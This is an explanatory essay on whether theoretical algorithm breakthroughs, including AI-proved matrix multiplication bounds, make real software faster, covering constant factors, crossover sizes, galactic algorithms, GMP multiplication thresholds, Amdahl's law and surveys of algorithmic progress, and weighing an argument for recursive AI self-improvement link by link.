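# Do theoretical breakthroughs in algorithms make software faster, and could they drive recursive AI improvement?

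## The question and the terms it uses

Multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers) is one of the most frequent operations in computing, and AI systems spend much of their time on it. Since the 1960s, theorists have looked for the method that uses the fewest arithmetic operations. In October and November 2026, AI systems at OpenAI proved that the fewest operations possible for n × n matrices grows like n raised to the power 9/4. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, compared the week of the second proof to the beginning of an AI singularity, a runaway acceleration of AI, and hoped that it would stay confined to hard mathematics problems.

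Yet nobody multiplies matrices any faster than before. OpenAI's October proof shows that fast algorithms exist without constructing one. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a catalogue of the methods in that release, notes that the proof gives "no competitive finite matrix size", meaning that it identifies no matrix size at which a new method beats an old one. Two computer scientists soon supplied explicit algorithms, Shpilka (2026) in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* and, three days later, Pass (2026) in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*. A programmer could in principle implement and run Pass's algorithm, but Pass calls it "galactic" because the constants that the formula leaves out are enormous.

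AI settled a question about speed that had been open for more than fifty years, but software did not get faster. Whether this is typical of such theorems matters for the larger claim that AI systems able to do algorithm theory on their own would soon make AI software much more efficient, and so speed up their own improvement. Judging that claim requires a few terms from the theory of algorithms.

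### How theorists count cost

Theorists state the number of steps an algorithm takes as a function of the input size, n. Depending on the problem, n may be the number of digits in a number, rows in a matrix or junctions in a road network. The school method of multiplying two n-digit numbers takes n² multiplications of single digits, which is nine for three-digit numbers. For two numbers of a billion digits each it is 10¹⁸, which would take a computer a little over thirty years at a billion operations a second, according to *A faster method for multiplying very big numbers*, a notice from the French national research organisation CNRS. A method that Schönhage and Strassen found in 1971 takes about thirty seconds on a laptop.

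O-notation is shorthand for this kind of growth. It keeps only the fastest-growing term and drops that term's multiplier, called the constant factor. An algorithm that takes 5n² + 300n steps is O(n²), and so is one that takes n²/10 steps, although at n = 1,000 the first needs 5.3 million steps and the second 100,000, a 53-fold difference. The notation shows how cost grows with n. When a large n doubles, the cost of an O(n²) algorithm roughly quadruples, while that of an O(n³) algorithm goes up about eightfold.

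A table of exponents is easy to misread as a table of running times, because exponents leave out each algorithm's constant factor. For matrices with 10,000 rows, the textbook method's n³ is 10¹², the n^2.81 of Strassen's 1969 method is about 1.7 × 10¹¹, and n^(9/4) is 10⁹. The last figure is a thousandth of the first, but the n^(9/4) algorithm is unusable because of its constant factor.

How much damage a constant can do depends on how far apart the growth rates are. Castro, Clementino and de Freitas (2025), in *Implementation and Experimental Analysis of the Duan et al. (2025) Algorithm*, worked this out for a celebrated recent result on finding shortest routes through a network. On sparse networks, where each junction has only a few roads, the standard method, which Dijkstra published in 1959, grows as n log n. (The logarithm of n, to base 2, is the number of times one can halve n before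 reaching 1.) The new algorithm grows as n (log n)^(2/3). Write c₁ for Dijkstra's constant factor and c₂ for the newer one's. The new algorithm is faster once

c₂ · n (log n)^(2/3) < c₁ · n log n, that is, once log n > (c₂/c₁)³.

That threshold is the crossover size. If the new constant is twice the old one, the crossover comes at n = 256. If it is five times as large, the crossover is around 10³⁸, and at ten times it is around 10³⁰¹. In experiments by Castro and colleagues on random networks of about 33 million junctions, Dijkstra's method took 22 seconds and the new one took 84. They estimate that a network would need vastly more than 10⁶⁷ junctions before their worst-case version of the new algorithm was faster. The crossover sizes are so large because of the cube in the formula, which is there because the two growth rates differ by so little. If they had differed by a factor of n, a constant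 ten times as large would have put the crossover at n = 10.

A small improvement in growth rate can be worthwhile when the constant factors are similar. *Speed Thrills* (2026), an account of timed demonstrations for first- and second-year students, reports that improvements as small as a factor of log n saved a useful amount of time, and that the benefit grew with the size of the problem.

A stated growth rate usually describes the worst case, meaning the input of each size that takes the most steps. Typical inputs may take far fewer. For example, a simple version of the sorting method quicksort splits a list around its first entry, then sorts the two parts in the same way. It makes about 25 million comparisons on a million entries in random order. If the entries are already in order, each split separates only one entry from the rest, and the count rises to half a trillion. Programmers therefore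 choose the splitting entry more carefully, and variants of quicksort remain in everyday use.

An algorithm with a strong worst-case guarantee may protect its users against inputs they never meet. A commenter on the theorist Richard Lipton's blog post about impractical algorithms argued that problems that arise naturally are seldom adversarial. Large systems of equations in practice tend to have mostly zero coefficients or some other regular structure, and the commenter thought programs that exploit this structure gain much more than Strassen-type methods would. The commenter gave no measurements, but the exponent of matrix multiplication does leave out such structure, because it concerns arbitrary matrices.

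An upper bound on the cost of a problem is, in effect, an algorithm: whoever exhibits one has shown that the cost need be no higher. A lower bound is a proof that no algorithm in some stated model can do better. For matrices there is an easy one. The product of two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices has 100 million entries, any method has to write them all down, and so the exponent cannot be less than 2. OpenAI's November theorem raises that floor. As Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains, any exact method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n from 2 upward, which comes to half a billion at n = 10,000. The previous best floor, by Markus Bläser, was about 2.5n², or 250 million at that size. (Below about 625 rows Bläser's is still the higher of the two, so lower bounds have crossover sizes as well.)

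People sometimes believe in a lower bound for a long time without a proof. In 1960 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov told a seminar in Moscow that no general procedure could multiply n-digit numbers in fewer than n² steps. Anatoly Karatsuba, who was in the audience, found one within a week, according to Quanta Magazine. His method replaces some of the multiplications with a few additions and subtractions, so multiplying two two-digit numbers takes three small multiplications instead of four.

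A proved lower bound limits how much theory can still deliver. No future theorem, by a human or a machine, will bring the exponent of matrix multiplication below 2, because the algorithm must produce all n² entries of the result. The exponent could still fall from the best known bound of about 2.37. Gains could also come from smaller constant factors, methods for matrices with special structure, approximate answers where they suffice, and better hardware.

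### Galactic algorithms

Pass calls his own result "galactic", a term from Lipton's *Galactic Algorithms* (2010). Lipton defines a galactic algorithm as one that has wonderful asymptotic behaviour but is never used to compute anything. His colleague Ken Regan suggested the name because such algorithms might be useful on data sets of galactic size, though not on any that exist on Earth.

Lipton's first example is an algorithm of his own for finding approximate equilibria of games, which are strategies from which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. It runs in time n^(c log n / ε²), so for ε = 0.1 the exponent is a hundred times c log n. His most extreme example comes from the graph minor theorem of Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour, which guarantees an efficient test for a huge family of network properties. The constants in the test's running time are so large that the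 computer scientist David Johnson said he would prefer, for any network that fits into the known universe, an algorithm taking n⁷⁰ steps to a constant-time one with a Robertson–Seymour constant.

Some of the other examples were disputed. Lipton counted Strassen's method as galactic, but Michael Mitzenmacher, who sets it as a programming exercise every year, objected that his students' versions beat ordinary code on matrices of a few hundred rows. Others answered that the ordinary code was badly written and that a well-tuned version would beat Strassen's method up to much larger sizes. Another reader suggested a new scheme for computing on encrypted data as a galactic algorithm. Someone else replied that people had already implemented it, and Lipton conceded the point. Whether an algorithm is galactic therefore depends on its rivals and the machines of the day, and can change over time.

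That is one reason Lipton thought galactic algorithms valuable. An algorithm that is impractical on one generation of hardware may be practical on the next. Robert Gallager's error-correcting codes of 1960 went largely unused for three decades because decoding them took too much computation, and many communication systems now depend on them. An impractical algorithm may also contain a technique that later, practical ones borrow, which Lipton says happens all the time. Or it may start a line of research in which each paper reduces the running time until the algorithm is practical. It may also refute a lower bound that everyone believed. If someone found a factoring algorithm with a huge but polynomial running time (one that grows as some fixed power of n), it would change what researchers believe about factoring even if it were too slow to use.

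Refuting a conjecture does not speed up any program by itself. The other routes can lead to faster programs, but they need further work or better machines. Lipton gives no figures for how often that work succeeds or how long it takes, and both matter a good deal here. Past delays may also be a poor guide to future ones if AI systems can also do the follow-up work, a possibility Lipton had no reason to consider in 2010.

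### The takeoff argument in five links

The general argument for recursive AI improvement concerns AI research as a whole rather than theorems in particular. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen once AI systems can do all AI research and development by themselves. These systems would improve AI software, which would provide more and better automated researchers to improve it again, all on a roughly fixed stock of chips. But further improvements would get harder to find, because the easy discoveries come first. Eth and Davidson compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown, and summarize the comparison as a number r, the returns to software research. They conclude that the feedback loop is probably strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. They also name two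 obstacles, a shortage of computing power for experiments and the months that each training run takes, but think both have plausible workarounds.

The version that starts from algorithm theory is more specific, and it needs more to go right:

1. AI systems produce new theorems about algorithms, cheaply and in quantity.
2. Somebody, human or machine, turns the theorems into programs that run faster on inputs of a size that people actually have.
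3. Those programs do work on which the training and running of AI systems spend a lot of computation.
4. AI, now cheaper, does more AI research.
5. The research yields new gains faster than further gains become harder to find.

Producing theorems already looks cheap. In August 2026 OpenAI put the cost of finding solutions to ten open problems in mathematics at roughly $2,000 in total, at its own prices for model output. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (2026), a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the announcement. People wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and the model then produced a version of each that a computer can check line by line.

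This version differs from the general one at the second and third links. A program can become much faster and still be irrelevant to AI. If a task takes up 1 percent of the computation, speeding it up can save at most 1 percent. The sources of progress that Eth and Davidson list are neural network design, training methods, data, and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it act on its own). Researchers can improve all of these by experiment, without proving anything. A software intelligence explosion could therefore still happen through such experiments, even if the chain from theorem to cheaper AI broke at the second or third link. Skill at proving theorems might even help with those experiments if it is a sign of skill at AI research in general, but that is a separate argument that needs its own evidence.

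The next sections cover each link in turn, starting with the step from theorem to faster program, which has by far the longest record.

### Three meanings of "algorithmic progress"

Much of the confusion on this subject arises because people use one phrase for three different things. Theorists use it to mean a better growth rate, such as an exponent of 9/4 instead of the previous record of about 2.371.

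Programmers may mean better code for the same method. In the discussion under Lipton's post, one reader estimated that a moderately careful version of textbook matrix multiplication, which takes an afternoon to write, runs about ten times faster than a student's three nested loops, mainly because it fetches data from memory in a better order. Another cited a test in which highly tuned library code ran 38 times faster than simple code, apparently with the same O(n³) method. A third calculated that a matrix would need 155,201 rows before Strassen's better exponent gave a tenfold speedup, assuming the same constant factor for both methods, which favors Strassen. *Speed Thrills* gives a smaller example of better code, a program for finding prime numbers that its designers rewrote to save memory. The program also ran faster, though the algorithm stayed the same.

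In writing about AI, the phrase usually means better methods for building and training models. The usual measure is the algorithmic efficiency gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the computation needed to reach the same performance. A method that reaches an old test score with half the computation counts as a gain of two, whether or not anyone can explain why it works. Growth rates in the theorist's sense need not change, since the new method may multiply matrices the same way as the old one but multiply fewer of them or use better data. A figure for how fast AI software improves therefore doesn't measure how much theorems contribute to the improvement.

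## From a better growth rate to a shorter running time

Suppose the old method for some problem takes a·n^p steps and a new one takes b·n^q, where q is smaller than p but b is larger than a. The new method is faster when

b · n^q < a · n^p.

Dividing both sides by a · n^q gives b/a < n^(p−q), so the crossover size is

n* = (b/a)^(1/(p−q)).

Suppose an old method needs 2n³ steps and a new one needs 1,000 · n^2.5. The new constant is 500 times as large and the exponents differ by 0.5, so the crossover n* is 500², or 250,000. If n is the number of rows in a square matrix, a matrix of that size has 62.5 billion entries and takes up 500 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry. The gain grows slowly beyond the crossover. The new method is (n/n*)^(p−q) times as fast as the old one at size n, so it is only twice as fast at n = 1,000,000. A tenfold gain would require 25 million rows, and storing one matrix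 of that size would take five petabytes.

The difference between the exponents is in the denominator, so crossover sizes explode as it shrinks:

| New constant ÷ old constant | Exponents differ by 1 | by 0.5 | by 0.1 | by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1,024 | about 10³⁰ |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 500 | 500 | 250,000 | about 10²⁷ | about 10²⁷⁰ |

For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

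When the exponents are far apart, the constants hardly matter. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, a programmer's essay with examples from the author's own work, describes a method from Facebook for judging how close people are to their friends. The published method took on the order of n⁴ steps for someone with n friends, and this was reduced to n² with some thought. For someone with 500 friends, that cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 250,000. Even if the new constant had been 10,000 times the old one, the n² version would have been faster for anyone with more than 100 friends.

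The essay claims that a better growth rate is usually either useless or good for a gain of a thousandfold or more. This is too strong, because *Speed Thrills* demonstrates modest but useful gains from a single factor of log n. But the formula explains why both extremes are common. The essay's large gains came from reordering loops, adding an index to a database or skipping the zeros in a matrix. These are standard techniques that somebody had failed to apply, and none needed a new theorem.

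### Integer multiplication, one method at a time

There is a long series of methods for multiplying large whole numbers, each with a better growth rate than the last. The GNU Multiple Precision Arithmetic Library (GMP), a free and widely used program, chooses among them. All the major computer algebra systems rely on GMP, according to Harvey and van der Hoeven's *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*. The *Multiplication* page of GMP's manual lists seven methods, which the library uses in turn as the numbers get longer. GMP measures length in limbs, each of which is 64 bits on current processors, or about 19 decimal digits.

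For short numbers GMP uses the school method, with limbs in place of digits. Next comes Karatsuba's. Cut each number in two, so that x = x₁B + x₀ and y = y₁B + y₀, where B is the place value of the cut. The product is

x₁y₁B² + (x₁y₀ + x₀y₁)B + x₀y₀,

which seems to need four multiplications. But the bracket in the middle equals x₁y₁ + x₀y₀ − (x₁ − x₀)(y₁ − y₀), so three are enough. For 47 × 83 they are 4 × 8 = 32, 7 × 3 = 21 and (4 − 7)(8 − 3) = −15. The middle term is 32 + 21 + 15 = 68, and 3,200 + 680 + 21 = 3,901. Applying the trick again to each of the smaller products brings the exponent down from 2 to log 3/log 2, about 1.585.

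GMP's *Karatsuba Multiplication* models the running time of both methods. If the school method takes time aN² + bN + c on numbers of N limbs, then one round of Karatsuba's method takes three multiplications of half the length, plus additions that take dN + e, for a total of ¾aN² + (3/2)bN + 3c + dN + e. Ignoring the constant terms c and e, Karatsuba's method is faster above a crossover of N = (2b + 4d)/a. Here a is the time for one limb-by-limb product. A programmer who reduces a makes every multiplication faster but also raises the crossover, because the school method benefits more. Chip designers have done much the same thing. Quanta Magazine reports that multiplication has caught up with addition on modern hardware, which makes it less useful to replace multiplications with additions.

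Karatsuba's formula is the simplest case of a general approach, as GMP's *Toom 3-Way Multiplication* explains. The Toom–Cook methods, which use this approach, cut each number into k pieces and treat the pieces as the coefficients of a polynomial. The product of the two polynomials has 2k − 1 coefficients, so its values at 2k − 1 points determine it, and each value takes one small multiplication. With three pieces that is five multiplications instead of nine, and with four it is seven instead of sixteen. Using more pieces lowers the exponent further, but evaluating the polynomials and recovering the coefficients then takes more additions and small divisions, which raises the constant factor.

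Schönhage and Strassen's 1971 method splits each number into very many pieces. It evaluates the polynomials with the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which uses points where the evaluations share most of their work, so evaluating at m points takes about m log m steps instead of m². The version in GMP does its arithmetic on remainders after division by a number of the form 2^N + 1. This allows powers of two to serve as the evaluation points, and multiplying by a power of two only shifts the bits. The running time grows as n log n log log n.

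GMP's developers do not calculate the sizes at which to switch. A tuning program times the methods on each kind of processor. The lead developer, Torbjörn Granlund (2015), published the results for Intel's Skylake chips, and later those for its Alder Lake chips (Granlund (2022) used a newer compiler as well):

| Method | Growth | Starts at, Skylake | Starts at, Alder Lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karatsuba | n^1.585 | 26 limbs (500 digits) | 13 limbs (250 digits) |
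| Toom–Cook, 3 pieces | n^1.465 | 73 limbs (1,400 digits) | 97 limbs (1,900 digits) |
| Toom–Cook, 4 pieces | n^1.404 | 208 limbs (4,000 digits) | 148 limbs (2,900 digits) |
| Schönhage–Strassen | n log n log log n | 4,736 limbs (91,000 digits) | 2,496 limbs (48,000 digits) |

Two more Toom–Cook variants fall between the last two rows. Many users never multiply numbers large enough to reach those rows. A 2,048-bit number, a common size in public-key encryption, has 32 limbs, and GMP would multiply two such numbers by Karatsuba's method on either chip. The switching points depend on more than the processor. GMP's *MUL_TOOM8H_THRESHOLD* (2025), a table of measurements for the largest Toom–Cook variant, lists switching points of 393 and 542 limbs, a difference of more than a third, for two machines with the same Apple chip but different operating systems.

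Theorists have found multiplication algorithms with better growth rates than Schönhage and Strassen's, but GMP has not adopted them. In 2007 Martin Fürer replaced the factor log log n with K^(log* n), where log* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm before the result is 1 or less. log* n hardly grows, and with logarithms to base 2 it equals 5 for every n from 65,537 to 2^65,536. Later work reduced K to 4. For numbers of a trillion bits, the new factor is therefore 4⁵, or 1,024, while the log log n it replaced is only about 5.

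In 2019 Harvey and van der Hoeven removed the extra factor and reached O(n log n), probably the best possible growth rate, though nobody has proved that. Their algorithm turns the problem into a Fourier transform in d dimensions and breaks this into smaller multiplications, which it handles in the same way. From each level of this recursion to the next, the total time for the transforms is multiplied by K/d, where K is a new constant, equal to 1,728 in their main proof. They choose d = 1,729, so each level takes slightly less time than the one before. But a grid with 1,729 dimensions has about 10⁵²⁰ points even if it is only two points wide in each. They list optimisations that reduce K to 8, so nine dimensions would be enough, but they say they did not attempt to make the method practical.

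Harvey explained in *Multiplication of two numbers is easy, right?*, an article for The Conversation, that the proof works only for numbers with more digits than there are hydrogen atoms in the observable universe. When asked how long numbers would have to be for the algorithm to help, he and van der Hoeven answered "We have no idea", ScienceAlert reported. Van der Hoeven told Quanta that he hoped for a threefold gain at most.

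The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2019) objected to calling such a method faster. He argued that growth rates are not even a model of running time, and that scientists should make predictions that apply to our universe. He is right about the O(n log n) algorithm. But the same kind of analysis led to Schönhage and Strassen's method, which multiplies billion-digit numbers in thirty seconds in the CNRS example. That method removed nearly a whole factor of n from the growth rate. The remaining log log n factor is about 5 for numbers of that length, so removing it could make multiplication at most about five times faster if the constants were equal.

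### What an operation count leaves out

Arithmetic often takes up only a small part of a calculation's running time. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, and fetching a number from main memory instead can take as long as a hundred or more multiplications. An operation count leaves out this delay, so a method that does less arithmetic on scattered data may well be slower. Better use of the cache accounts for most of the tenfold gain that one of Lipton's readers estimated for careful matrix code. *True Stories* gives a more extreme example. For matrices of 1,000 rows, the standard numerical library was more than 3,000 times as fast as simple Python loops, mainly because its code is compiled and uses the cache well. Large-number arithmetic has the same problem. In *Improvements for mpn_mul_fft*, Jeunder Yu rewrote GMP's FFT code without recursion because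 keeping data close together matters a great deal for long transforms.

Modern chips also carry out many operations at once, as long as the operations are alike and do not depend on each other's results. If each step of an algorithm needs the result of the step before, most of the chip is idle, however few steps there are. Rearranging a calculation can make it faster without reducing the number of operations. A commenter on the essay mentions Striped Smith–Waterman, a version of a standard method for comparing gene or protein sequences, which runs two to eight times faster because it uses instructions that act on several numbers at a time.

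Rounding is another difficulty. Computers store most non-whole numbers to a fixed number of digits, and fast methods often save multiplications by adding numbers together and subtracting them again later. With eight digits, 12,345,678.4 and 12,345,677.6 both round to 12,345,678, so their difference is computed as 0 instead of 0.8. An FFT that uses ordinary complex numbers has to carry enough extra digits for every result to round to the correct whole number. Schönhage and Strassen's remainder arithmetic avoids the problem because it is exact. One variant of Fürer's algorithm also avoids it by using a different number system, but has a larger K.

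A fast method may also need extra memory for intermediate results. In a discussion on the GMP mailing list, Paul Zimmermann estimated that multiplying two n-bit numbers by Schönhage and Strassen's method takes about 12n bits of memory, 8n of them beyond the inputs and the output. By that estimate, a machine with 16 gigabytes could multiply numbers of up to 3.2 billion digits. Granlund (2010), in *Schönhage-Strassen*, thought the total was closer to 10n. On either estimate, the machine runs out of memory at a size where the multiplication would still take only minutes.

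Inputs can also be easier than the worst case. The satisfiability problem is to determine whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. Nobody knows an algorithm that is efficient on every formula, yet existing programs solve some formulas with millions of variables, as Digulescu notes in *Towards Solving NP-Complete and Other Hard Problems Efficiently in Practice*. The simplex method, a standard tool for planning problems, also runs far faster in practice than in its worst case.

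*True Stories* gives an example of easy inputs. A program counted how often each French word appeared opposite each English word in 100,000 translated sentences. It checked all 900 million word pairs against every sentence, which took about 90 trillion checks. Most pairs never occur together, so a version that looked only at pairs within each sentence needed about 10 million checks.

Finally, somebody has to write and maintain the code. The tuning file for Alder Lake alone has 225 lines, including a table of 190 entries for choosing the size of the FFT, and other processors need their own files. Simpler code is sometimes faster even when it does slightly more arithmetic. Karatsuba's method needs only five additions of half-length numbers, but GMP uses six because the extra function calls needed to avoid the sixth would take more time than they saved. Lampson (2021), in *Hints and Principles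 for Computer System Design*, puts "Keep it simple" first among his most important hints, and includes brute force among the ways to follow it. Old methods are also still worth improving. *FFT multiplication* (Zimmermann, 2019) offered GMP's users a re-engineered version of the 1971 algorithm, with a script to tune it for their own machines.

AI systems that write and test code could reduce the cost of implementing a new algorithm, and could search for ways to organize its computation to suit the cache and parallel hardware. But they could not make the algorithm worthwhile on inputs too short to reach the crossover point, where it becomes faster than the alternative.

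### The part of the program that stays slow

Suppose a program spends a fraction f of its time on one task, and a new method makes that task s times as fast. If the program used to take an hour, the rest of it still takes 1 − f hours and the improved task takes f/s. The program as a whole is therefore

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast as before. This is Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl.

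Take a program that spends 40 percent of its time multiplying matrices. The new method from the first example, which was twice as fast at a million rows, would make the program 1.25 times as fast. Making multiplication a thousand times faster would make the program about 1.67 times as fast, and so would making it instantaneous, because the other 60 percent of the original running time remains. Repeated improvements to the same task also soon help much less. After one tenfold improvement, multiplication takes up only about 6 percent of the running time, and a second tenfold improvement makes the program just 6 percent faster. For a program to keep getting faster, all its time-consuming parts have to improve.

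The fraction f can be large for a basic operation, however, because so much else depends on it. Harvey and van der Hoeven list division, roots, greatest common divisors and the digits of π among the calculations that reduce to integer multiplication, so a faster way to multiply speeds up all of them. People also change what they compute when a task becomes much faster. *True Stories* reports that skipping the zeros in a matrix made it possible to go from problems of about a thousand items to a company's entire database. Amdahl's law compares running times for the same work, so it leaves out the value of a calculation that nobody would have attempted with the old method.

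## How fast algorithms have improved across the field

The history of integer multiplication may not be typical. Broad claims about progress in algorithms have often rested on a single case. In 2010, the US president's council of science advisers wrote that better algorithms had brought far larger gains than faster processors in many areas, citing progress in linear programming as evidence. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, objected that nobody knew whether linear programming was representative, and surveyed the whole field.

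Sherry and Thompson looked at what 20 leading computer science departments teach, settled on 11 subjects, and chose a textbook per subject for each decade since the 1960s, 57 in all. They included a problem if a textbook discussed it and at least one research paper addressed it, which gave them 113 problems. They call all the algorithms for one problem a family, and they traced the families' histories through 1,137 research papers. A family has eight algorithms on average, but only 1.44 of those after the first count as improvements, because an improvement has to lower the worst-case growth rate of an exact method.

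To turn this history into a yearly rate, they pick an input size n and work out how many steps the old and the new algorithm take at that size, ignoring constant factors. Over t years,

yearly improvement = (old steps / new steps)^(1/t) − 1.

One of Sherry and Thompson's examples is the maximum subarray problem, which asks for the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. Ulf Grenander posed it in 1977 with a method that took on the order of n³ steps for a list of n numbers. By 1982 Jay Kadane had a method that took on the order of n steps. For a list of a million numbers, the ratio between the two is 10¹², or an improvement of 93 percent a year when spread over the 42 years to 2019. The annual rate is 39 percent for a thousand numbers and 168 percent for a billion. These rates make the progress look steady, but all of it happened in the first five years, and no more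 is possible because any method has to read the whole list. Sherry and Thompson stress that algorithms improve in large, infrequent steps, while hardware improved smoothly.

Their yardstick for hardware is a standard test of processor speed. Scores on it rose about 50,000-fold in the four decades after 1978, or roughly 32 percent a year. The comparison depends heavily on n:

| Input size n | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly improvement of the median family |
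|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median family improves faster than hardware only when n reaches about a trillion. n measures the whole input, so a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has n = 1 million. An earlier draft, *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, used 128 families and found 17, 30 and 45 percent, so the result does not depend on how problems are divided into families.

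Rates of improvement varied widely around the median. Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even on large inputs, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year.

### From exponential to polynomial time

The algorithm families that improved fastest did so through exponential speedups. *How quickly do algorithms improve?* (Gordon, 2021) compares an exponential problem to a combination lock, where each extra dial multiplies the number of combinations by ten. Four dials give 10,000 combinations, and 50 give 10⁵⁰. With polynomial growth, the number of steps for n items grows no faster than a fixed power of n, so one more item adds comparatively little.

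One problem that made this jump is choosing the order in which to multiply a chain of matrices of different shapes. The order affects the amount of work but not the result. In an example from *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021), one order for three matrices takes 432 multiplications and the other takes 280. Trying every order is impractical for long chains, because 20 matrices allow 1.77 billion orders. But the last multiplication always combines the results of two shorter chains, and the best overall order must use the best order for each of them. An algorithm can therefore solve each short chain once, store the answers and use them to solve longer chains. It has to compare only 1,330 possible splits for 20 matrices and 10,660 for 40, even though 40 matrices allow about 7 × 10²⁰ orders.

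Constant factors are irrelevant when an algorithm improves from exponential to polynomial time. At n = 1,000, going from 2ⁿ steps to n³ reduces the number of steps by a factor of about 10²⁹², equivalent to a factor of nearly 700,000 every year for 50 years. A few algorithm families with gains this large would dominate any average, so the medians and shares are better measures of progress across the field.

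The enormous rates can reflect a problem becoming solvable rather than a program becoming faster. Nobody ever ran the exponential method on a thousand matrices, so nobody's program became 10²⁹² times faster. Similarly, Sherry and Thompson record no improvement when an algorithm family goes from one exponential running time to a shorter one, because neither algorithm would finish on a large input.

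Exponential gains are also hard to repeat. Liu collected the best lower bounds for the same 113 families and found that 64 percent already have an algorithm with the best possible growth rate. In another 15 percent, the remaining gap is smaller than a factor of n. Only four families still have room for an exponential improvement. These counts assume that some widely believed but unproved conjectures are true. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) cites the same line of work for a lower figure, saying that around half of the problems already have optimal algorithms. This lack of room probably explains much of the slowdown from the 1970s, when about a third of the known families improved, to the 2010s, when 7 percent did.

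This limits what automated theory research can achieve. On most textbook problems, even a far better theorist could not improve the growth rate of exact, worst-case algorithms unless one of those conjectures is false. Accepting approximate answers is one way around the limit.

### Approximate answers and memory

Li and colleagues surveyed what researchers have gained from approximation algorithms, which guarantee an answer within a stated distance of the correct one. The survey covered 118 problems, an expanded version of Sherry and Thompson's list, and found that only about a fifth benefited. It also compared three problems in detail at n = 10⁶ and found two very different patterns.

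The first problem is to find the shortest routes between all pairs of junctions in a network. The ordinary exact methods take on the order of V³ steps for V junctions. A 1999 method takes on the order of V^2.5 · √(log V) steps, but its routes may be up to two links too long. In a dense network with 1,400 junctions and a million links, it needs about a twelfth as many steps if the constant factors are equal. Li and colleagues find that such gains are small and that later exact algorithms sometimes match them. But the only exact algorithm in their comparison that beats V³ relies on fast matrix multiplication, which is often impractical, so an approximate method may still be the better choice.

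The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of stops. Every known exact method takes exponential time, and solving one case with 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. The first polynomial approximation therefore brought an enormous speedup for a million stops, and several smaller ones followed. One approximation method takes about n³ steps for n stops and guarantees a trip at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. According to Li and colleagues, it handles 100,000 stops in minutes. At a billion steps a second, 100,000³ steps would take more than eleven days, so the worst-case count must greatly overstate the actual work.

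The set cover problem is to choose as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain every item. Approximation brings a similar speedup, from exponential to roughly n² steps, but with a much weaker guarantee. The answer may use several times as many sets as necessary, by a factor that grows like the natural logarithm of n, which is about 14 for a million items. Theorists have good evidence that no efficient algorithm can guarantee much better.

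Li and colleagues found that approximation gave no noticeable speedup for 85 to 90 percent of the 118 problems, whatever the input size or allowed error. Most of the others had huge speedups.

Fewer operations do not help much if a program spends its time waiting for data. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) examines how much working memory algorithms need for the same 118 problems. For about 80 percent of them, the rate at which memory use grows with input size has not improved since the first algorithm. For the other 20 percent, the memory savings on inputs of a billion items grew faster than the speed of main memory. That speed rose by only about 3 percent a year after 2000, but for most of these problems the savings also outpaced memory capacity, which rose by 24 percent a year.

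For 84 percent of the problems, there is already an algorithm whose memory use grows no faster than the input, so the 80 percent is less bad than it sounds. When memory use does grow faster, a program can run out of memory on fairly small inputs. An algorithm that stores n² numbers fills 32 gigabytes at n = 64,000. Rome and colleagues also found that in 17 percent of the problems, the algorithm with the best running time is not the one that needs the least memory, so a theoretical improvement in running time can make a program's memory problem worse.

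### What the surveys leave out

All these surveys use worst-case growth rates, which leave out constant factors, and newer algorithms might have larger constants. Sherry and Thompson tested whether this changes the results. Only 11 percent of the papers gave a count of steps, so the two researchers counted the steps themselves from the outlines of the algorithms. Counting sort, for example, grows as n, but it goes through the data four times, so they counted 4n. They could do this for both the first and last algorithm in 65 percent of the families. The improvements were almost the same with constants as without them.

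That is good evidence that very large constants are the exception among textbook problems, but weaker evidence about running times. Sherry and Thompson acknowledge that complicated algorithms may have larger constants and also be harder to count, so constants could be larger in the missing 35 percent. Their count also leaves out delays in fetching data and choices in writing the code. Those coding choices alone can change performance by orders of magnitude, according to *Methodology of Algorithm Engineering* (2023).

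Comparing the first algorithm for a problem with the latest also reveals little about whether the most recent improvement saved time, which often depends on constant factors. A comparison that ignores those factors would rate the new shortest-path algorithm that Castro and colleagues timed as almost three times as fast as Dijkstra's method on their largest networks, but it took almost four times as long.

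The surveys also give every problem the same weight. Sorting a list by comparing its entries, which programs do constantly, counts as one family, and so does computing Gröbner bases, a specialised tool of algebra. None of the surveys records whether anybody used an algorithm. No study seems to have measured running-time constants or adoption across a comparable range of algorithms, and Sherry and Thompson's step counts come closest. *Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension* (2025) reports which algorithms some programmers had written themselves, from bubble sort, a slow method that students learn first, to Raft, which keeps groups of computers in agreement. But the study was not designed to measure how common each one is, and it calls for research on which algorithms matter most in practice.

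The 43 percent figure describes theoretical improvements on inputs of a billion items. Users may have gained less, because nobody implemented the algorithm or its constant factor was too large. They may also have gained more, through better code, parallel hardware and methods that work well on typical inputs without a better theoretical guarantee. *Optimization in Theory and Practice* (2025) cites such methods as one reason for the usual advice not to choose an algorithm by its complexity bound alone.

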